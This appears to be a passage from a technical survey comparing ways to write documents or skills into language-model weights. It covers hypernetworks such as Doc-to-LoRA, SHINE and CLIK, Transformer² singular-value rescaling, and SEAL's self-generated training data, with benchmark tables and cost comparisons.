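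Doc-to-LoRA's meta-training applies context distillation to a large collection of documents. For a document $c$, a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c,x,y}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta+H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The collection had about 3.2 million passages, mostly educational web pages, with an average of 277 tokens in the training examples. A larger model, Gemma-3-12B, wrote ten questions for each web passage in two rounds of five. The second prompt included the first five questions so that the new ones would cover different material. Charakorn and colleagues discarded the larger model's answers and had Gemma-2-2B answer the questions with the passage in its prompt. For each token of these answers, they recorded the scores of the 16 most likely candidates as the hypernetwork's training target.

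These scores contain more information than the chosen words alone because they also show which alternatives the model gave a high probability. Halfway through training, a hypernetwork that learned from the scores reached 81.9% of the text-in-prompt result on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, while one trained to predict only the next word of each answer reached 76.3%. But learning from the scores also teaches the hypernetwork to reproduce any mistakes the base model makes when it reads the text.

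Training was unstable when it began with passages split into several chunks, so the hypernetwork first trained for 80,000 steps on whole passages, then for 20,000 steps on passages randomly split into up to eight chunks.

### How much the adapter recalls

Charakorn and colleagues first tested recall by hiding a sentence with a four-digit number in a long, irrelevant text. The base model had to report the number using only the adapter. The hypernetwork had trained on texts of 32 to 256 tokens in up to eight chunks, but accuracy stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens in 40 chunks, then declined gradually. Gemma-2-2B can take only 8,000 tokens in its prompt, and its accuracy when reading the text there dropped sharply beyond that limit.

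The test shows that stacking adapters can work on texts far longer than those used in training. In a text of 40 chunks, only one contains the number, and the adapters generated from the other 39 must not interfere with that chunk's adapter.

The experiment used a simplified hypernetwork that read activations from only one layer and was trained directly on the correct answer. The question was the same in every training example and in the final test, so the network could learn to look for one kind of sentence and ignore everything else. The answer was only four digits, or about 13 bits of information, so the experiment doesn't show that an adapter can hold 40,000 tokens' worth of content.

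Ordinary reading tests are harder because the hypernetwork gets no information about which detail a question will cover. The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the model's wording matches the reference answer.

| Test | Score with the text in the prompt | Doc-to-LoRA, share of that score |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (facts in a passage) | 86.9 | 81.4% |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 45.4 | 65.5% |
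| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 74.6 | 90.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (long texts) | 33.9 | 85.7% |
| MultiFieldQA (long texts) | 39.4 | 48.1% |
| QASPER (research papers) | 38.4 | 53.4% |

For SQuAD, Charakorn and colleagues also give a headline figure of 82.5%. Part of that comes from the base model, which gets some answers right without the passage. The model's recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in its reply, was 18.5% with no passage, 74.0% with the adapter and 88.6% with the passage in the prompt. The adapter therefore provides about 79% of the gain in recall from having the passage in the prompt. Writing the adapter took less than a second, while context distillation on generated questions took more than 100 seconds and was less accurate on SQuAD.

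The training collection included examples from SQuAD, DROP and ROPES. Without them, the SQuAD result rose slightly to 83.8% and the DROP result fell to 57.4%, so recall of plain facts didn't depend on training on SQuAD examples. Increasing the adapter's rank from 8 to 16 raised the results to 89.6% on SQuAD and 71.1% on DROP, which suggests that the adapter's size partly limited recall.

Results were uneven on long texts, which had up to 32,000 tokens, while the longest training passage had 2,344. The adapter's result on 2WikiMultihopQA was strong relative to a low text-in-prompt score, and it recovered only about half of that score on the other two datasets. When Charakorn and colleagues used Mistral-7B as the base model, every method of storing long texts in the weights did about as badly as giving the model no text at all, and they had no explanation for this.

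In a more surprising test, Charakorn and colleagues trained a version of the hypernetwork on activations from Gemma-3-4B, a model that can process images, using only text. They then showed Gemma-3-4B photographs and applied the resulting adapters to Gemma-2-2B, which can process only text. With these adapters, Gemma-2-2B picked the right label out of ten for 75% of the photographs. The hypernetwork evidently learned something more general than how to copy words into weights, although Gemma-3-4B had already recognised the objects.

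### Writing all the layers together

In Doc-to-LoRA, each layer's adapter depends only on the activations that enter that layer, not on later layers or the adapters for other layers. In fine-tuning, the error signal travels from the last layer back to the first, so the changes to early layers depend on the later ones.

Generative Adapter, which Chen, Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, has the same limitation. According to Liu and colleagues, it adds up the outer product of each token's activation $h_t$ with itself at every layer:

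$$S_t = S_{t-1} + h_t h_t^\top$$

This is the additive rule of the fast weight programmers, with the same vector as key and value. Trained matrices then convert the sum into a low-rank weight change. A running sum makes it easy to add more text later, but the conversion requires many parameters. Each matrix changed requires four large trained matrices, so covering the whole base model would take a hypernetwork of about the same size. Generative Adapter changes only the attention output projection in each layer.

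SHINE avoids this problem by having the language model itself produce most of the numbers. It appends 148 learned "memory" vectors to the document, and Qwen3-8B processes the whole sequence with an extra trained adapter of rank 128, which adds information from the text to the memory vectors. At each of the 36 layers, these vectors form a block of 148 × 4,096 = 606,208 numbers, exactly as many as there are in a rank-8 adapter for all seven of the layer's matrices.

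A small four-layer transformer then passes information between the memory vectors, alternately across the layers of the base model and within each layer. SHINE splits the resulting vectors and rearranges their entries into the matrices $A$ and $B$, so it doesn't need the giant output layer that was the main obstacle for earlier hypernetworks. Liu and colleagues compare the exchange across layers to backpropagation, because information from deep layers can reach shallow ones.

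They also tried building in more knowledge of how LoRA works by letting the vectors for a given $A$ attend only to those for the matching $B$. This version learned faster at first but ended up worse than the version with unrestricted attention within each layer.

CLIK, described in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), instead divides the adapter into small pieces and represents each one by a vector that at first identifies only the piece's layer and its position within that layer. These vectors then pass through 12 blocks. In each block, they exchange information within and across layers and attend to the document's activations, which CLIK averages over all the base model's layers with learned weights. The document therefore influences the adapter 12 times, whereas SHINE has to put all the information it will use into the memory vectors beforehand.

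CLIK's generator has about a billion weights, roughly a quarter as many as its base model, Qwen3-4B. It writes a rank-16 adapter for the three feed-forward matrices in each of the 36 layers, 21.2 million numbers in all.

Zhong and colleagues tested how much the exchange of information contributes by removing parts of it while keeping the generator about the same size. The full generator averaged 30.0 on six reading tests. The average fell to 27.6 without the exchange across layers, 19.8 without the exchange within layers, and 11.4 without either. Writing the pieces separately clearly hurts performance, as Liu and colleagues had argued, but the exchange within layers mattered much more than the flow from deep layers to shallow ones that they emphasised.

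Much of CLIK's adapter was nearly the same for every document. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a smaller variant, CLIK-B, which generates only the matrix $B$ of each down projection and uses fixed, trained values for everything else. CLIK-B writes 1.5 million numbers per document instead of 21.2 million and still scored 26.4, though the loss was greater on tests that require combining several facts. Zhyper had already shown that task adapters can share most of their numbers, and this seems largely true of document adapters too.

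### What each system practises

The four systems also differ in what their training asks of the adapter.

| System | Base model in its main tests | What it writes | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Adapter | Mistral-7B, among others | One attention matrix per layer | Next-word prediction on general text, then existing question sets |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma-2-2B | Rank 8, one feed-forward matrix per layer | The base model's answers, first with whole passages and then with chunks |
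| SHINE | Qwen3-8B | Rank 8, all seven matrices per layer | Rebuilding texts, then several questions per text, then one |
| CLIK | Qwen3-4B | Rank 16, three feed-forward matrices per layer | The base model's answers to five questions per passage |

SHINE learns to store texts before it learns to answer questions about them. Its pretraining uses the same two tasks as LatentSkill's, reproducing a complete text and completing one with the last 10% to 30% missing.

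Few public datasets have many questions about the same text, so Liu and colleagues made their own for the question stage. A language model wrote 15 questions and answers for each text, ten about details and five about the main ideas, then checked the answers against the text. The resulting dataset had 366,000 training texts and made up 76% of the data for this stage. A last stage used standard question sets, including the training parts of SQuAD and several multi-step benchmarks.

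On its own 15-question benchmark, SHINE had an F1 score of 55.6. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the reply's words that belong to the reference answer. The base model scored 23.2 without the text and 69.4 with it, so the adapter provided about 70% of the gain from having the text. On SQuAD, SHINE scored 63.6, while the base model scored 22.0 without the text and 86.8 with it.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, SHINE scored 60.2, higher than the 48.7 scored by a model that read the text directly. The adapter doesn't need to contain more than the text to do this, because SHINE, unlike the comparison model, had trained on examples from that benchmark and could learn the expected form of the answers.

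CLIK's training is simpler. It has one stage, uses passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and includes no instructions about the length or form of an answer. The base model writes both the questions and the answers. Adding training examples from SQuAD, DROP and ROPES raised CLIK's average on those three tests only from 36.7 to 37.6, so familiarity with the benchmarks explains little of its performance. When instructed to output only the answer, CLIK scored 46.3 on SQuAD. The base model scored 15.1 without the passage and 71.1 with it.

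### Longer texts and new text

Recall drops quickly as a text gets longer. Liu and colleagues lengthened the SQuAD passages by adding irrelevant ones. SHINE's score fell from 63.6 to 53.4 at an average of 512 tokens, 44.5 at about 1,000 and 37.5 at about 2,000. With the same texts in the prompt, the base model's score stayed near 85. The longest texts exceeded the 1,150 tokens SHINE was trained on, which explains some of the drop, but its score had already fallen ten points at 512.

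Doc-to-LoRA's near-perfect result at 40,000 tokens is consistent with this, because the hidden-number test let the hypernetwork discard everything except one predictable sentence. SHINE's adapter had to support questions about any sentence, so every irrelevant passage took up some of its limited capacity.

SHINE-R, a variant for long texts, also processes a document in chunks and stacks the adapters. Unlike Doc-to-LoRA, it updates the adapter after each chunk and the base model uses the updated adapter to read the next one, so early chunks can affect how it stores later ones. After further training on texts of up to 18,000 tokens, it scored 32.7 on long documents from HotpotQA, a multi-step question-answering benchmark. The base model scored 27.0 without the text and 55.9 with it, so the adapters provided about a fifth of the improvement that the text gave. Liu and colleagues think limited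 training accounts for much of the remaining gap.

Revising an existing adapter is harder than stacking new ones. Zhong and colleagues gave CLIK's generator the previous adapter in place of its empty slots, along with the latest question and answer from a conversation. The average SQuAD score over five turns was 25.2, compared with 46.3 when they left the first adapter unchanged. The generator had no training for this task. Another difficulty, which also affected Text-to-LoRA's attempts to copy adapters, was that different pairs of $A$ and $B$ can produce the same weight change.

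### Why the published scores can't be ranked

The same system can get very different scores in different papers. On SQuAD, Generative Adapter scored 63.2 in Charakorn et al., 70.3 in Liu et al. and 30.1 in Zhong et al. In its developers' tests, Doc-to-LoRA reached 81% of the score achieved by putting the text in the prompt, but it reached only 42% in Zhong et al. The papers used different base models, training data and instructions, and didn't all calculate the score the same way.

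Answer length has a particularly large effect on scores. Reference answers are often only a few words long, so a correct answer in a full sentence gets a low F1 score. With Mistral-7B as the base model, Generative Adapter had an F1 of 63.2, compared with 51.5 for Doc-to-LoRA and 51.9 for the base model with the passage in its prompt. But its recall was only 64.3%, compared with 83.5% for Doc-to-LoRA and 91.9% for the base model. Generative Adapter got a higher F1 because its answers were short, although they contained less of the correct information. Recall favors long answers, because they are more likely to include the right words somewhere.

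Zhong and colleagues made the fairest comparison so far by retraining Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE on the same base model and the same texts as CLIK, with adapters of the same shape. They also tested facts that no model could have learned beforehand. One test used passages about fictional people and places. Another used pairs of passages identical except for one invented detail, and counted how often the model answered correctly for both.

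| Method | Average F1 on six reading tests | Invented facts | Both passages of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 16.8 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Doc-to-LoRA, retrained | 13.6 | 44.9% | 22.8% |
| SHINE, retrained | 21.2 | 54.6% | 34.9% |
| CLIK | 30.0 | 67.4% | 56.3% |
| Text in the prompt | 50.4 | 91.4% | 88.6% |

Doc-to-LoRA did worse on F1 than having no text, yet it answered 45% of the questions about invented facts, which the base model could hardly answer. Its low F1 score mostly reflects long answers. On SQuAD, its recall was 79.1%, close to CLIK's 81.7%, but its precision was about half as high. The original Doc-to-LoRA was trained on questions with instructions about the form of the answer, and the retrained version was not. SHINE was also at a disadvantage because it was retrained only on questions and answers, without the pretraining that teaches it to rebuild whole texts.

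The questions about invented facts are better evidence of storage, and CLIK was clearly ahead on them under these conditions. But it still got about a third of them wrong, compared with 9% when the text was in the prompt.

It is less certain how much of CLIK's lead comes from its design. Zhong and colleagues attribute the lead to the architecture because CLIK still beat the other two systems when they were enlarged to have as many weights as CLIK's generator. But CLIK took about 39,000 hours of processor time to train, compared with 24,000 for the enlarged SHINE. A half-size CLIK trained for about as long as the enlarged SHINE scored 23.7, slightly less than SHINE's 25.3. CLIK-B is stronger evidence for the design because it scored 26.4 after only about 10,000 hours.

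## What can be gained by only rescaling existing weights?

Zhyper and CLIK-B generate few numbers because most of the adapter is fixed. Transformer² strengthens or weakens parts of the base model's own matrices instead of adding an adapter. Sun and colleagues, who published it in January 2025, argue that a pretrained model often already has the abilities a task requires, so fine-tuning should make those abilities easier to use rather than add new ones.

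### Directions and strengths

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into its components. Besides a strength $\sigma_i$, the singular value, each component has an input direction $v_i$ and an output direction $u_i$:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

When the matrix multiplies an input vector, the amount of the input that lies along $v_i$ comes out along $u_i$, multiplied by $\sigma_i$. The input directions $v_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions $u_i$. By convention, the components are ordered from largest $\sigma_i$ to smallest.

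Singular-value fine-tuning leaves the directions alone and multiplies each strength by a learned number $z_i$:

$$W' = \sum_i z_i\, \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) traces this method to a 2022 paper by another group, although Sun and colleagues call it novel. The newer part of Transformer² is choosing or mixing the learned numbers for each task.

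As an example, the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ multiplies the first number of an input by 3 and the second by 1. Its strengths are 3 and 1, and its directions are the two axes. The multipliers $(0.5, 2)$ turn it into $\mathrm{diag}(1.5, 2)$, so the input $(1, 0)$ gives $(1.5, 0)$ instead of $(3, 0)$. No choice of multipliers can make this input produce anything along the second axis, because the first input direction leads only to the first output direction. A rank-1 LoRA adapter can do this easily:

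$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\ 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(1, 0)$ now gives $(3, 2)$. But the rank-1 adapter couldn't have produced $\mathrm{diag}(1.5, 2)$, because changing both components of the original is a rank-2 change. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, rescaling can change all 4,096 components, while a rank-8 adapter can act on only eight directions.

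Rescaling still uses only a sixteenth as many numbers as the rank-8 adapter. For Meta's open model Llama-3-8B, a full set of multipliers had 0.58 million numbers. The rank-16 LoRA adapters that Sun and colleagues used for comparison had 6.8 million, even though those adapters changed only the query and value projections.

### Training one set of multipliers per skill

Each skill has its own set of multipliers, with one vector $z$ per matrix. Sun and colleagues trained three sets per model: one on GSM8K (grade-school math problems), one on MBPP-Pro (Python programming) and one on ARC-Easy (school science questions).

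They used reinforcement learning. The model answers a question $x$ with the current multipliers, and a program compares the answer $\hat y$ with the correct one, $y$. The reward $r$ is 1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. Gradient descent then adjusts the multipliers to maximise

$$J(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(\hat y, y)\,\log p_{z}(\hat y \mid x)\,\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{z}\,\|\,p\big)$$

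where $p$ is the original model and $p_z$ the rescaled one. The first term makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. The second, with a small weight $\lambda$, keeps the model's behaviour close to the original.

This needs only a final answer to check against, not a worked solution. But as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, a base model that almost never answers correctly would earn almost no positive rewards to learn from.

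### Three ways to choose

At inference, Transformer² runs the model twice. The first pass identifies the kind of task in the prompt, and the second answers the prompt using adjusted weights. Sun and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the adjustment.

The simplest way to choose the multipliers is to prompt the model to assign the question to one of the trained skills or to "others". The software then loads the multipliers for that skill, or leaves the weights unchanged for "others".

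A classifier does the same job more accurately. It is the base model with an extra set of multipliers, which Sun and colleagues trained to classify questions by skill. The software loads this set for the first pass and the chosen skill's set for the second.

The third method mixes the skills, using a few example questions with known answers. With $K$ skills, the new multipliers for each matrix are

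$$z' = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k z_k$$

If the mathematics multipliers for two components are $(1.2, 0.9)$ and the programming ones are $(0.8, 1.1)$, mixing them in proportions of 0.75 and 0.25 gives $(1.1, 0.95)$. Averaging makes sense because the $i$-th multiplier always applies to the same component. Entries at the same position in the $A$ and $B$ matrices of separately trained LoRA adapters don't correspond in this way.

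A search program finds the mixing weights $\alpha_k$ by drawing random candidates, running the model with each on the example questions, and keeping those that score best. It centres the next round of candidates on the average of the best ones and repeats this up to 100 times. The main experiments used ten example questions. The simplest version searches over three numbers, one per skill.

With the prompt method, the extra pass less than doubles the running time, because the model writes only a category name. It took 13% as long as the second pass on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 19% as long on the HumanEval programming test. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, it took 47% as long, because the answers there are also very short.

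The search is much slower, but it runs only once per task. A light version with three examples and ten rounds took about 11 minutes on ARC-Challenge and scored 82.1, compared with 82.6 for the full search and 80.6 for the base model. The full search can test about 33 times as many answers, so at the same speed it could take around six hours, which is reasonable for thousands of similar questions but not for a single one.

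### Small gains on related tasks

On GSM8K, one of the tasks used for training, rescaling raised Llama-3-8B's score from 75.9 to 79.2 and Mistral-7B's from 42.8 to 49.7. With LoRA, the scores were 77.2 and 44.7. Across three models and three training tasks, rescaling beat LoRA in six of nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in two.

The next table shows results on tasks absent from training. For LoRA, Sun and colleagues tried the adapters from all the training tasks on each test and reported the best score.

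| Model and method | MATH | HumanEval | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B alone | 24.5 | 61.0 | 80.6 |
| Best LoRA | 24.1 | 52.4 | 81.1 |
| Transformer², prompt | 25.2 | 61.6 | 81.7 |
| Transformer², classifier | 25.2 | 62.8 | 81.4 |
| Transformer², search | 25.5 | 63.0 | 82.6 |
| Mistral-7B alone | 13.0 | 43.3 | 71.8 |
| Best LoRA | 13.2 | 37.8 | 75.8 |
| Transformer², prompt | 11.9 | 43.9 | 72.4 |
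| Transformer², classifier | 11.6 | 43.9 | 74.8 |
| Transformer², search | 13.4 | 47.4 | 75.5 |

The search scored highest of the three selection methods on every test, but most of the gains are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the prompt method's gain of 0.6 points for each model is one more solved problem. The search results are also slightly inflated, because Sun and colleagues had no validation data for choosing between versions of the search and reported the best result from those they tried.

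These three tasks, one each in mathematics, programming and science, were new to the multipliers but closely related to the training tasks. Even so, choosing the matching skill didn't always help. On MATH, both classification methods left Mistral-7B below its original score. The search for a MATH mixture gave the GSM8K multipliers the lowest weight of the three for both models. Sun and colleagues suggest that competition problems depend more on logical reasoning than on grade-school arithmetic. The search used only ten examples, so the low weight may also be partly due to chance.

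One shared adapter accounted for most of Text-to-LoRA's gain, so the same could be true here. The closest check is an equal mixture of the three skills, which scored 24.5 on MATH with Llama-3-8B, no better than the base model. That suggests the choice of mixture matters, but it is a single reported case. Mixing the three text-only skills also improved the OKVQA score of a version of Llama-3-8B that accepts images. OKVQA is a set of questions about pictures, which is further from the training tasks than anything in the table.

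### Was LoRA a fair baseline?

The LoRA adapters learned to predict the next word of official solutions, while the multipliers learned from rewards. The comparison therefore changes the training method along with the form of the update. Sun and colleagues also ran the other two combinations on GSM8K, changing only attention matrices in Llama-3-8B, which scores 75.9 without any change:

| What changes | Next-word training | Reinforcement learning |
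|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 60.5 | 76.2 |
| LoRA adapter | 77.2 | 57.9 |

Each form of update worked with one training method and failed badly with the other. With next-word training, LoRA did far better than the multipliers. The multipliers gained only 0.3 points in this test, and most of their advantage in the main results came from also rescaling the feed-forward matrices.

LoRA's collapse under reinforcement learning is probably not typical. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train more than a dozen kinds of adapter on a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model. LoRA raised the model's average score on six mathematics tests from 40.5 to 42.5, while full fine-tuning raised it to 44.9. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA matched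 full fine-tuning in some cases.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues tried rates from 0.0002 to 0.05 for LoRA with reinforcement learning, while Yin and colleagues used 0.00001, a twentieth of the lowest rate in that range. The two experiments also used different models and algorithms, so the learning rate is only a likely cause.

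Two other methods that train only scaling factors did poorly in Yin and colleagues' tests, which didn't include singular-value fine-tuning. VeRA, which scales fixed random matrices, averaged 40.7, barely above the base model. IA³, which scales a model's internal activity, fell to 22.3. But in Sun and colleagues' tests, IA³ scored within about a point of singular-value fine-tuning on GSM8K, so results for these very small updates seem to depend heavily on the training set-up.

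### Moving a skill to another model

Sun and colleagues also applied multipliers trained on Llama-3-8B to Mistral-7B. The strongest component in a Llama matrix has no particular connection to the strongest one in the corresponding Mistral matrix, so there was little reason to expect this to work.

On the three unseen tasks, MATH fell from 13.0 to 12.0, HumanEval rose from 43.3 to 45.1, and ARC-Challenge rose from 71.8 to 72.0. Sun and colleagues describe this as positive transfer on two of the three tasks. On the three training tasks, two scores fell and the third rose by 0.1. The average change over all six tasks was almost zero.

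Shuffling the multipliers into a random order lowered all six scores, by about two points on average, so the order matters. But this doesn't prove that a skill moved from one model to the other. Shuffling can apply a large adjustment meant for a weak component to a strong one, which could lower scores even if the original order carried no skill. The two models also have similar architectures, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether transfer would work between models of different sizes.

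### Writing weights or selecting them?

Sakana AI's *Transformer²* describes a system that "dynamically adjusts its weights for various tasks". This is accurate in the sense that the model uses different weights depending on the prompt, without taking a gradient step when it answers. The system's search can also produce a set of multipliers that nobody trained.

On a narrower reading, the system selects updates that already exist. With the prompt or the classifier, the model outputs one of four category names, and a program looks up the matching weights. With the search, a program rather than a network produces the weight change, by trying mixtures of these updates on questions with known answers. This resembles a very small training run without gradients.

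Hypernetworks also combine stored patterns, so the line between selecting and writing is less sharp than this suggests. The output layer of Text-to-LoRA multiplies 512 numbers by learned weights, so every pair of matrices it produces is a weighted sum of 512 learned patterns plus a constant one. Transformer² mixes three patterns. But Text-to-LoRA computes the proportions from a description in one pass, and its meta-training shaped the patterns to work in combination, whereas Transformer² trained each skill separately.

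The narrower reading fits better, because Transformer² has no network that outputs a weight change. A hypernetwork that generated new multipliers for each prompt would qualify. Transformer² can only produce updates that mix its trained skills, so it can't turn an unfamiliar product manual into weights. Adding a skill takes another round of reinforcement learning.

### Do the directions have to change?

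Later studies looked at what ordinary fine-tuning does to singular values. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found them almost unchanged in the attention matrices after both next-word training and reinforcement learning. The models adapted mainly by rotating the singular vectors, which rescaling can't do.

This is weaker evidence against rescaling than it seems. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values, so even a small random change would consist almost entirely of rotation. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the singular values about as much as a random change would.

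Zhu and colleagues then tested which part of the change mattered. They took a model after more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning and restored the original strengths while keeping the new directions, and most of the improvement remained. Combining the new strengths with the original directions didn't produce comparable gains. In a separate experiment on a model with 1.7 billion weights, training only the directions led to strong gains, while training only the strengths led to limited ones. The strengths-only version had far fewer numbers to train, and a different training recipe might have suited it better. Still, the result makes it unlikely that rescaling can replace general fine-tuning.

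Rescaling fixed directions helps a model keep its old abilities. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B separately on eight tasks, including science questions, German text simplification and Python completion, and then retested it on GSM8K. With LoRA, the drop in GSM8K performance varied greatly from task to task. Rescaling preserved the old skill much more consistently but learned the new tasks less well. The experiment trained on example answers instead of rewards, and rescaling had also done badly with that kind of training in Sun and colleagues' tests.

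Several methods keep the decomposition but relax the restriction. SVFT, as Wang and colleagues describe it, also connects a limited number of input directions to the output directions of other components, which would solve the problem in the $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ example. TinyLoRA mixes directions by combining the strongest components through fixed random matrices. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that TinyLoRA can reduce an update to a single trained number, fewer than a set of multipliers would need.

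Wang and colleagues' own method, SVC, trains the strengths of all components and the directions of selected ones. To select them, it estimates how much changing each component's directions would help with the new task and how much it would disturb the model's processing of general text. After Llama-3-8B had learned the eight tasks one after another, SVC scored 51.6 on GSM8K and averaged 49.6 on the new tasks, while LoRA scored 44.2 and 46.0. When Wang and colleagues trained the directions of the same number of components but chose the most disruptive ones, the GSM8K score fell to 2.7. They didn't include plain rescaling in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much training the directions added.

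## How does this compare in speed with generating training data and fine-tuning on it?

A hypernetwork can write an adapter for a document in well under a second. Published systems that generate training data and fine-tune on it take between half a minute and half an hour per text. But a hypernetwork needs days of meta-training before its first update, while a language model can write usable training data with little or no preparation. Which method is faster overall therefore depends on how many texts there are and how good the answers have to be.

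### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, an MIT system in which a language model writes a self-edit and then trains on it. The paper's fact-learning experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights.

For each update, the model reads a passage and lists its implications, which can be inferences, consequences or restatements. The software fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list for ten epochs. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers against reference answers.

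An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the software runs a separate update with each one. It then keeps the best self-edit for each passage and fine-tunes the model on those 50, which makes similar self-edits more likely. Zweiger and colleagues ran this loop twice. They had tried two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, but training with them was unstable.

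The test used 200 new passages from SQuAD with 974 questions. In one version the model learned each passage separately, and in the other it learned all 200 in a single training run.

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
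| SEAL, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model learned almost nothing from training on the passage alone, so nearly all of the gain came from the extra text. SEAL's advantage over GPT-4.1 on single passages is 0.7 points, or about seven questions.

The wording of the request affected the score at least as much as the outer loop did. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the passage in a few ways instead of listing implications, it scored 49.4% without reinforcement, more than the 47.0% in the table. Two rounds of the outer loop raised this to 55.6%.

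In the second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B, a model with a billion weights, attempted puzzles from ARC, a benchmark that requires inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In each self-edit, the model set the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and chose which ready-made tools to use for producing extra examples, such as rotating or resizing the grids. After practice on 11 puzzles, it wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before practice. With the examples only in the prompt, the model solved none of the puzzles.

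The score covers only puzzles that Zweiger and colleagues selected because the small model could solve them with good settings, so it does not measure performance on ARC as a whole. One configuration designed by people solved all eight puzzles. The experiment shows that the model learned to choose workable settings, but not that it chose better ones than people would.

SEAL also forgets earlier passages as it learns new ones. Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on eight passages in succession and retested it on the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on these declined gradually but didn't collapse. The reward depended only on questions about the current passage, so training did nothing to discourage overwriting. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising lost accuracy on earlier tasks, which is also how the self-referential matrix learned to retain a task.

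A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), defines a self-edit more broadly as any procedure a system could run to improve itself, which in principle includes code that collects data or changes the software around the model. But the study restricts self-edits to training data and settings, as SEAL does, because the wider range is too hard to construct and test. It describes the model in SEAL as only filling in a fixed template. Since the choice of request affected SEAL's scores so much, letting a model search for better templates is a sensible next step.

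### Gradients and rewards

A hypernetwork can learn from the error in the updated model's answers by ordinary gradient descent. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, $\Delta W$ the generated weight change and $\phi$ the hypernetwork's weights, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta W}\,\frac{\partial \Delta W}{\partial \phi}$$

The first factor shows whether raising each number in the adapter would increase or reduce the error. Doc-to-LoRA's adapters contain 2.4 million numbers, so each training example provides 2.4 million of these signals. The second factor converts them into changes to the hypernetwork.

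SEAL can't do this, because a self-edit is text. A word is either in the list or not, so there is no slightly different word for a gradient to point towards. A whole training run also separates the text from the answers. Zweiger and colleagues therefore treat the result as a fixed reward $r$, which is 1 for a successful self-edit and 0 otherwise. For $N$ passages $C_i$ with $M$ self-edits each, they adjust the model in the direction

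$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\mathrm{SE}_{ij} \mid C_i)$$

Self-edits with a reward of 0 have no effect on training, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the successful ones. If five self-edits for a passage lead to 1, 2, 2, 4 and 2 correct answers, the fourth gets a reward of 1. The model then becomes more likely to write every line of that self-edit, including any that didn't help, because the reward doesn't distinguish between lines.

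Rewards also go out of date. A self-edit that helps the current model may not help the next version, which knows different things or learns differently, so each round needs new training runs.

Zweiger and colleagues report that evaluating one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. They tested each self-edit three times to reduce chance effects, so one round of the outer loop took 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 training runs. This took about six hours on two H100s, Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) widely used for AI, or about 58 seconds of GPU time per run.

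Doc-to-LoRA uses much less GPU time to get feedback. Charakorn and colleagues trained it for about five days on eight H200s, a later Nvidia GPU, with 100,000 gradient steps and more than 200,000 tokens of passages in each step. Passages averaged 277 tokens, so each took roughly 0.05 seconds of GPU time, about a thousandth of what SEAL needs for one run. The ratio is only approximate because the GPUs and base models differ.

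However, SEAL's training took far less compute in total, at about 24 GPU-hours for two rounds compared with 960 for Doc-to-LoRA. This is probably because SEAL starts from a model that can already write helpful text about a passage, while a new hypernetwork has to learn to write weights from scratch. Rewards are also more flexible because they work with any score and any update procedure, whereas a gradient can reach the hypernetwork only if every step between it and the loss is differentiable.

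SEAL's loop needs questions with known answers for every training passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself while the passage is still in its prompt. Doc-to-LoRA already generates its training data in much the same way.

### Cartridges

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) uses far more computation on each text. The method is for long texts that people ask about repeatedly, such as a patient's medical record or a company's annual report.

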